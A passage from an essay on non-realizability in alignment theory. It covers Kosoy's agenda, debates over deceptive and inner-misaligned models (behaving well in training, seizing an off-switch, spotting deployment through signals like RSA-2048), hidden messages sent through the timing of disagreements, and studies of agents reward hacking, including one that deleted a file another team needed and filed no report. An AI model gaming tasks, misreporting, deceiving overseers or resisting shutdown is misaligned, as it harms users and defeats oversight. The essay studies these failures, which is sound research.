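It can also fail. Suppose a learner considers only two coins, one that lands heads 30 percent of the time and one that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and the real coin is fair. The two hypotheses are equally good on average, but each head multiplies the odds on the 70 percent coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 10,000 flips, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner favors one of its two false hypotheses by more than 10^36 to one. Which one it favors depends on chance and can change later.

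Even when the condition holds, the learning coefficient measures how quickly a learner settles on the best setting available, not how far that setting is from the truth. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the theory is precise for Bayesian prediction, but that it is a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

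Many researchers think that training favours simple functions, so a simple truth gets a large effective weight. Classical theorems show that a learner choosing from a simple *class* of functions will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) say in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an *individual* function, and that kind of simplicity also depends on the language we use to describe the function. A preference for simple functions helps only if the truth is simple in the same sense. That is an assumption about the world or about how people collect data, and using a larger network doesn't make it true.

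### Has deep learning already found the right prior?

Kosoy gives the objection some support. She is looking for a prior nearly as broad as Solomonoff's but usable by a real computer, and in 2023 she called it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn with it. A theory of deep learning would then be one way to discover the prior, although she gives that research a lower priority than other approaches.

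Such a prior has to use structure in the world. If the world consists of 20 objects that can each be in ten states, it has 10^20 possible states, and no agent could learn about each one separately. A learner that treats the objects as mostly independent has only 200 object states to learn about. Deep networks may be good at finding this kind of structure.

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* sketches an argument that fitting a large network to data roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, and acknowledges that the argument involves a lot of hand-waving. *proof idea slt to ait* tries to prove the claim for Bayesian learning on neural networks, with limits on the length, running time and memory of the programs the network can imitate. A proof would show roughly how much weight a network gives to any rule that a short, fast program can compute.

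But it wouldn't make the real world realizable. The limits on running time and memory that make the prior usable also exclude any world that takes more computation than the network has. Kosoy makes the same point about feasible priors in general. She regards finding the right prior and dealing with non-realizability as separate problems, and she expects we may need a version of the prior made up of infra-Bayesian laws.

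### A world that grows with the model

Size helps most when the environment stays the same. The rules of Go don't become more complicated when someone trains a larger network to play. But once developers deploy a general-purpose model, the world contains that model, which *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* calls a circular reference. The world may also contain thousands of copies of the model and rival models of about the same size.

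A larger model still faces the limit on simulating itself. If 1,000 copies of it are working on different problems, an exact hypothesis about them will generally need at least 1,000 times as much computation as the model has. Doubling the model's computing power also doubles the computation each copy does, so this ratio stays the same at every size.

An approximate self-model is often good enough. A chess program can predict that it will score about half the points in a long match against its own copy, although it can't work out all of the copy's moves in advance. A robot can use its average workload to predict how warm its processor will get. People plan their week without simulating their own brains. If the agent's choices depend only on totals and averages like these, the objection is right that the agent doesn't need the exact truth.

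But a self-model can be accurate about each copy and still be wrong about all of them together. Suppose an AI carries out a plan only if three copies of it approve, and each copy wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful plans. If the AI treats its copies' mistakes as independent, it will predict that one harmful plan in a million gets through. But identical copies that read the same plan in the same way will make the same mistakes, so the true rate is one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times higher than the AI predicted.

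How much error could a safety guarantee tolerate? Suppose we prove that, if an AI's model of the world is correct, the AI has a chance of at most δ of causing a catastrophe in T actions. Now suppose the model is slightly wrong, and its log loss on what follows each action is higher than the truth's by an average of e. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

real chance of catastrophe ≤ δ + √(T × e / 2).

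If a million copies each take 1,000 actions, T is a billion. To keep the second term below 1 percent, e has to be below 2 × 10^−13. The coarse hypothesis that lost 0.05 per word predicted text well enough, but an error of that size is 250 billion times too large for this guarantee. No realistic amount of testing could confirm that a model meets the requirement.

The requirement is so strict because it counts every kind of error, including harmless ones. A guarantee could tolerate much larger errors if it limited only the errors that matter for safety. For example, suppose the AI's model never understates the chance of harm by more than a factor of ten, and the AI stops before its predicted risks add up to more than 0.1 percent. The real risk is then at most 1 percent, however badly the model predicts everything else. This guarantee needs only a partial claim about the world, similar to an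 infra-Bayesian law, rather than a complete true hypothesis. But somebody still has to show that the claim is true, and a larger model could violate it just as easily as a smaller one if it treated the mistakes of its identical copies as independent.

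## Whether other problems matter more

Someone could accept everything said so far about non-realizability and still think that alignment researchers should work on something else. Agents can fail for other reasons, several of which are on Kosoy's own list of key problems. To find out which of these problems are really forms of non-realizability, we can put the true environment among the agent's hypotheses, give it a reasonable prior probability, and see which problems disappear. A theory of alignment has to deal separately with any that remain.

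In this test, the agent's prior gives the truth some probability (a "grain of truth") but not certainty. An agent already certain of the truth would have nothing to learn, so we could infer little about learning from the test.

### Traps and passwords

Solving non-realizability would not remove traps, since the agent whose first press decided everything already had the true machine among its hypotheses. According to Kosoy's agenda, traps also make planning hard. Finding the policy with the best expected result can take an infeasible amount of computation, even if the prior covers only a few simple, deterministic hypotheses.

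An agent can sometimes avoid a trap by doing a small test first. Suppose it can pay one coin to read a label that names the safe button and is right 99 percent of the time. Its expected loss over 1,000 rounds falls from 500 coins to about 11. People avoid many dangers this way, for example by prodding a possible snake with a stick before they pick it up. But the agent has to be right about what the label means. If someone has swapped the labels and none of the agent's hypotheses allows for that, it will press the ruinous button with 99 percent probability. So traps are a separate problem, but they also make a false hypothesis more harmful.

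The *password guessing game* has no traps. A terminal accepts a password of 40 binary digits. A wrong entry clears the screen, and after a correct one the agent can earn a coin every round from then on. The agent's hypothesis class covers every possible password, so it includes the true environment, which takes only about 40 bits to describe. But the agent can only guess, which takes about 550 billion attempts on average, or 700,000 years at one digit per second.

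Theorists would like a regret bound such as K × τ × √T, where K is the length in bits of the environment's description, τ is the longest time it takes to get from one state to another, and T is the number of rounds. With K and τ both about 40, this bound would be about 1.6 billion coins over a trillion rounds, but the agent's actual regret is about 990 billion.

Kosoy proposes changing how regret is measured. The password is random, so reasoning can't find it sooner. We could therefore compare the agent with the best policy for "a terminal with a random password" instead of the one for this particular password. That policy also has to guess, so an agent that guesses efficiently has no regret. To do this in general, Kosoy suggests splitting an environment's description into a structured part, which the agent should learn, and a random part, which nobody could expect it to learn. She hasn't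 yet proved a regret bound of this kind.

### Goals about things the agent never sees

In the standard theory, an agent's reward depends only on what it observes. But we might want an AI to reduce the number of people who have malaria, whether or not it ever observes them. Kosoy calls the problem of describing such goals *value ontology*.

Suppose an AI buys mosquito nets every month from one of two suppliers. One supplier's nets prevent ten cases of malaria a month and the other's prevent none, but the AI gets the same delivery receipt from both. It considers both possibilities about which supplier is better, one of which is true, and it can switch suppliers at any time, so there is no trap. But the receipts never change the odds it gives each possibility. Whatever the AI does, under one of the two possibilities it fails to prevent an average of at least five cases a month that it could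 have prevented.

A single survey of malaria cases would solve this problem, if the AI could pay for one. The important question is therefore whether the AI can take any action that lets it observe the outcome it cares about. Kosoy's agenda refers to an existing theory, partial monitoring, that answers this question for simple environments and shows how low the regret can be in each.

A true hypothesis might even make matters worse. If it describes the world as particles and forces, with nothing labelled "person" or "malaria", the AI doesn't know which arrangements of particles its goal is about. Alignment researchers often call this an ontological crisis. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy objects to the name because it presupposes a particular view of the problem, but she agrees that a theory needs goals that depend on unobserved things.

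### An agent at the centre of its universe

AIXI prefers hypotheses that give a short description of its own observations. Physicists apply Occam's razor differently, calling a theory simple if its equations for particles and fields are simple, even if the colours that reach somebody's eye would be complicated to calculate. Kosoy calls AIXI's special treatment of its own inputs and outputs *Cartesian privilege*.

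Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 1,000 bits to write down the laws of physics and another 400 to specify which part of the universe is the AI's camera. A rival hypothesis, that somebody is simulating the camera's pictures, takes 1,350 bits. A simplicity prior then favours the rival by 2^50, or about 10^15 to one. If the rival makes the same predictions as the truth until one important day, no evidence can correct the AI before then. A false prediction on that day may discredit the rival, but the AI may already have acted on the prediction and done something irreversible.

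This problem also remains when the true hypothesis is in the class. The rival hypothesis is more plausible for a powerful AI, because someone might have a reason to simulate what it sees to influence its decisions.

Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the universe and the computations that take place in it, without starting from any one agent's point of view. She conjectures that two such agents will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. An AI and its user would then tend to agree about whether they were in a simulation. The conjecture is still informal, and it helps only if people form beliefs roughly as these agents do.

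### Can a regret bound rule out the wrong goal?

*Inner misalignment* means that a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. Steven Byrnes thinks this can happen in two ways. Training might produce a planner inside a network, with a goal that merely coincided with good performance. Or the developers might build a planner on purpose and let it learn its own model of the world. They need code that connects the intended goal to things in that model, and the code may connect it to the wrong ones.

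Kosoy hopes to rule out such failures indirectly, by choosing an objective on which an AI would score badly if it seized control of its own off-switch. A proof that the AI has low regret on this objective would then show that it won't seize the switch. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy, because every design that seems capable enough to matter also seems very hard to make safe.

Kosoy replies with an analogy to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure shows, without listing every possible attack, that none can succeed as long as some mathematical assumption holds, for instance that a certain function is hard to reverse. It is hard to find both the proof and assumptions that deserve our confidence. She uses the failures that worry Byrnes to check whether she has accidentally assumed a problem away in her models.

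The indirect argument is logically sound. If a regret bound applies to the real system, that system can't seize its off-switch and score badly as a result. But Byrnes doubts that anyone could prove such a bound for a system that can invent new concepts.

He compares inventing concepts to playing a video game. A thinker can make many possible moves, such as looking for an analogy or testing whether a pattern generalizes. Each move affects which ones make sense later, and the thinker often learns only in hindsight which were good. So the system has to learn from experience which thoughts are worth having. If it is helping someone invent a microscope, it might notice a link between lenses and an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, make learning that mathematics a subgoal, and plan how to do it. It is then pursuing goals while it learns, and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any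 of them.

If Byrnes is right, no general proof could show that such systems have low regret, because some of them don't. A proof would have to rely on whatever keeps the safe ones safe, so anyone writing one would have to solve the inner alignment problem first. Byrnes says he has low confidence in all this.

Kosoy agrees that an AI has to learn what to think about, and says she is trying to formalize this. In her setting, the agent can run programs and observe their outputs as well as act on the world, so deciding what to compute becomes part of the learning problem. She also denies having a particular class of algorithms in mind, since any algorithm could meet a regret bound.

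Byrnes had also said that inner misalignment seems impossible in a simple Bayesian learner, which only adjusts the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. Kosoy disagrees with that too. She thinks inner misalignment appears as harmful hypotheses in the prior. For example, a hypothesis might describe a planner that predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve its own purposes.

Byrnes's version of the problem remains because his planner could have a perfect model of the world and still have the wrong goal. Whether Kosoy's version remains depends on how the learner uses its hypotheses.

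### When the truth has a veto

Michael Cohen proposed a learner that imitates a person without having to rely on its most probable hypothesis alone. According to the comments under his post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the learner keeps track of every hypothesis whose current probability is above some threshold. If all of these hypotheses predict that the person would take the same action, the learner takes it. Otherwise, it asks the person to act and updates on the result.

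Suppose the true hypothesis about the person has a prior of one in a thousand, and a harmful hypothesis has all the rest. A learner that acts on its most probable hypothesis will follow the harmful one. Cohen's learner asks the person instead, because the two hypotheses make different predictions at the point where following the harmful one would cause harm. The harmful hypothesis then becomes less probable when its prediction turns out to be wrong.

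This works as long as the truth stays above the threshold. A standard inequality gives

chance that the truth ever falls below the threshold ≤ threshold / prior probability of the truth.

With a threshold of one in a million, that chance is at most one in a thousand over an unlimited future. So a true hypothesis can protect the learner even against a harmful one that starts out 999 times as probable.

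The protection takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to consult every hypothesis above the threshold, and there could be up to a million. Ordinary deep learning produces one network at a time. Developers could train many and compare them, but Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term inner alignment, points out that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might all have the same flaw.

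Hubinger argues that if training finds only one model, it doesn't help much that a good model is somewhere in the class. Take two models that use the same planning code and differ only in their goals. The aligned model has to contain a full description of what we want. The deceptive one can have almost any goal, because it will behave well during training in order to pursue that goal later. The difference between the two models' lengths is therefore roughly

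length of the aligned goal − length of the deceptive goal.

If the aligned goal takes 10,000 bits to specify and the deceptive one takes 100, a simplicity prior favours the deceptive model by a factor of 2^9,900. The two models behave identically in training, so more training data doesn't change that ratio. I chose these figures to illustrate the argument. It also assumes that a capable planner will work out how to deceive without any extra code.

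Kosoy suggested training a predictor in artificial worlds, where mistakes do no harm. It would score 0 for handing control to the user. For predicting what the user will do, it would score

1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (predicted probability + ε) / (true probability + ε),

where δ and ε are small positive numbers. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction scores 0.1. A predictor that gives a 50 percent chance to something the user would never do scores −44.9, so it should hand over control unless it is confident. She offered this formula only as a first sketch.

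If we draw the artificial worlds and the real world from the same distribution, the predictor can't tell which one it is in. If it fails in exactly one of n + 1 worlds, that world is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it behaves well in n artificial worlds and then fails in the real one is at most 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 artificial worlds, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Each artificial world would have to run for as long as people intend to use the system, which Kosoy admits would be impractical without further ideas.

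Hubinger objected that a useful AI will be able to tell training from real use. For example, an AI with internet access can find out the date. It could also wait for someone to publish the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody knows how to factor. Its testers couldn't fake that signal, because they don't know the factors.

Kosoy replied that this objection is really about realizability. If an AI can tell it is in the real world, the real world isn't like a random draw from the training worlds. She thought Hubinger should therefore concede that the main weakness of Cohen's proposal was its realizability assumption rather than the difference between Bayesian methods and deep learning. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lies there if that is what realizability means, but seriously doubted that the assumption could ever hold in practice.

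Hubinger and Kosoy had been using "realizability" differently. Hubinger meant that the good model has some prior probability, which is the grain of truth we assume in our test. Kosoy meant that the real world is like one more sample from the prior, which is a much stronger assumption. With only a grain of truth, inner misalignment remains a problem for a method that finds a single model. Under Kosoy's assumption, enough testing would catch most of it.

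### When the leading hypothesis keeps changing

Cohen's guarantee fails if none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Abram Demski explained why in comments under his post, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Suppose an AI is learning to imitate Sally, who has many small quirks that can't be inferred from one another. A benign hypothesis is right about her feelings about flowers, and a harmful one is right about her feelings about butter. If butter becomes a big part of Sally's life for a while, the benign hypothesis may lose so much probability that the learner stops consulting it. The remaining hypotheses could then agree on something disastrous.

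Suppose each surprise about Sally favours one hypothesis over the other by 7 to 3, and is equally likely to favour either. With a threshold of one in a million, the learner stops consulting the benign hypothesis once the harmful one is 17 surprises ahead. This is certain to happen eventually, and more likely than not to happen within about 650 surprises. Lowering the threshold to one in a trillion only raises that number to about 2,400. The learner would be much less likely to drop a true hypothesis, because the evidence would on average raise its probability.

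Cohen replied that if a harmful hypothesis can include facts about butter, a benign one can too, so what matters is the total probability of each kind. Cohen also argued that an intelligent system would invent new hypotheses, including one that combined the facts about butter and flowers. The last reply was that because an AI doesn't run forever, the benign hypothesis that is best at the end can never have fallen too far behind, so some threshold would have been low enough to keep it.

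These replies are reasonable, but they replace the assumption of a true hypothesis with assumptions about which false hypotheses the AI will think of. Nobody would know in advance how low to set the threshold. Demski was undecided about Cohen's first reply.

Demski was more worried that a harmful hypothesis could send a message by timing its disagreements, which determine when the AI asks a person for help. Cohen answered that each harmful hypothesis gets only one such chance before its false prediction discredits it, and that a message of around 20 bits seems too short to cause a catastrophe. Either way, this worry doesn't depend on non-realizability, since the AI would ask for help in the same way if one of its other hypotheses were true.

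### Do agents cheat because they don't know better?

AI agents already do things that their users don't want, and we can ask whether a better picture of the world would stop them. One example is *reward hacking*, which is cheating on a task to get credit for it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported a wider range, with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

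We can't tell from these rates why the agents cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A better model of its situation would have prevented the deletion if the agent didn't realize that anyone needed the file, but not if it knew and deleted the file anyway.

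Telling agents the rules is one way to separate these explanations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after such instructions. Ignorance of the rules can't explain the remaining cheating, unless the agents misunderstood the instructions. The large drop is harder to interpret, because an agent that cared only about its score would also have a reason to stop cheating if it expected to fail automatically.

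Asking the models doesn't settle the matter either. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, and all five cheated. When asked afterwards, the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute says it uses the word cheating "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

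Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. Copying a rejected cheat is odd both for an agent that only wants its work accepted and for one that wants to do the task honestly. Perhaps many of these agents tend to repeat what they see, a tendency that involves no false belief and hardly counts as a goal.

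The habit also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with no examples from teammates, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. The first group's aims may have changed, or they may have reasonably concluded that their supervisors accept cheating. InternetUA also mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That study is better evidence of a problem with aims, since a mistaken belief about how one task is marked wouldn't obviously lead to misbehaviour elsewhere.

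So at least some current failures would probably still happen even if the agents understood their situation perfectly. But behaviour alone often can't show whether an agent has a wrong aim or a wrong belief about what people will reward, for the same reason that it couldn't show whether the person with the phone habit wanted to read.

### Questions that may have no answer

Martín Soto suspects that some of the rival problems will never have solutions because the questions are confused. He compares the puzzles of embedded agency to the paradox of the heap, which is about how many grains of sand make a heap. There is no exact number, because the word "heap" isn't that precise, and once we see this we stop looking for one.

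Soto's main example is counterfactuals, or what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An agent needs to answer such questions to choose an action, but perhaps every exact definition of a counterfactual gives absurd answers in some cases. Similarly, if we want an AI to produce a cure for cancer and do nothing else, it needs to know which side effects are a normal part of producing a cure. There may be no neat rule for that, only many human judgements about particular cases.

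He could easily be right about these examples, which would explain why philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. But his argument doesn't apply to all of embedded agency. An agent with a million steps of computation can't run a hypothesis that needs two million, however we define our words. According to one reply to Soto, the puzzle about counterfactuals dissolves once we assume that agents have incomplete models of the world and imperfect knowledge of themselves. If so, taking non-realizability seriously would resolve the puzzle.

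### Reversing the test

We can also reverse the test by assuming that we have solved one of the other problems and asking whether non-realizability can still cause trouble. Examples from earlier sections show that it usually can.

| Suppose we have solved | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Traps | Bob can stop betting against Omega at any time, but he keeps losing because none of his hypotheses connects his bets with Omega's question. |
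| Goals about unseen things | An AI knows exactly which harms to avoid, but it approves too many harmful plans because it treats its copies' mistakes as independent. |
| Inner misalignment | The flattering AI wants only the approval that its training rewarded, but it gets less than it could because its model of users is too simple. |
| Limited computing power | AIXI can do unlimited computation, but it has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI. |

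The password game gives the same result. Kosoy would still want a theory of learning for cases where none of the learner's hypotheses is true, even if we accepted regret bounds that double with every extra bit in the environment's description.

Cartesian privilege is harder to separate, because Kosoy's solution to it is built on infra-Bayesianism, her answer to non-realizability.

The most interesting exception is Kosoy's model of agents that learn what to compute. No computable hypothesis can contain all the facts about what programs do, so mathematics is always non-realizable for these agents. But they may be able to hold a true hypothesis about the physical world, because "the world runs program P" can be a short statement even if P is far too slow for the agent to run. The agent could believe this statement and learn about P gradually. Similarly, a chess player who knows exactly which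 program an opponent is using may be unable to work out its next move, but can still learn that it tends to trade queens when it is ahead.

This resembles Pathak's learner, which could identify a function without being able to compute it. The approach requires the world to be computable, and Kosoy has only sketched how such an agent might learn. If it worked, the agent's remaining mistakes would be about what programs do. The agent could correct many of them by running more programs, which is usually much safer than experimenting on the world.
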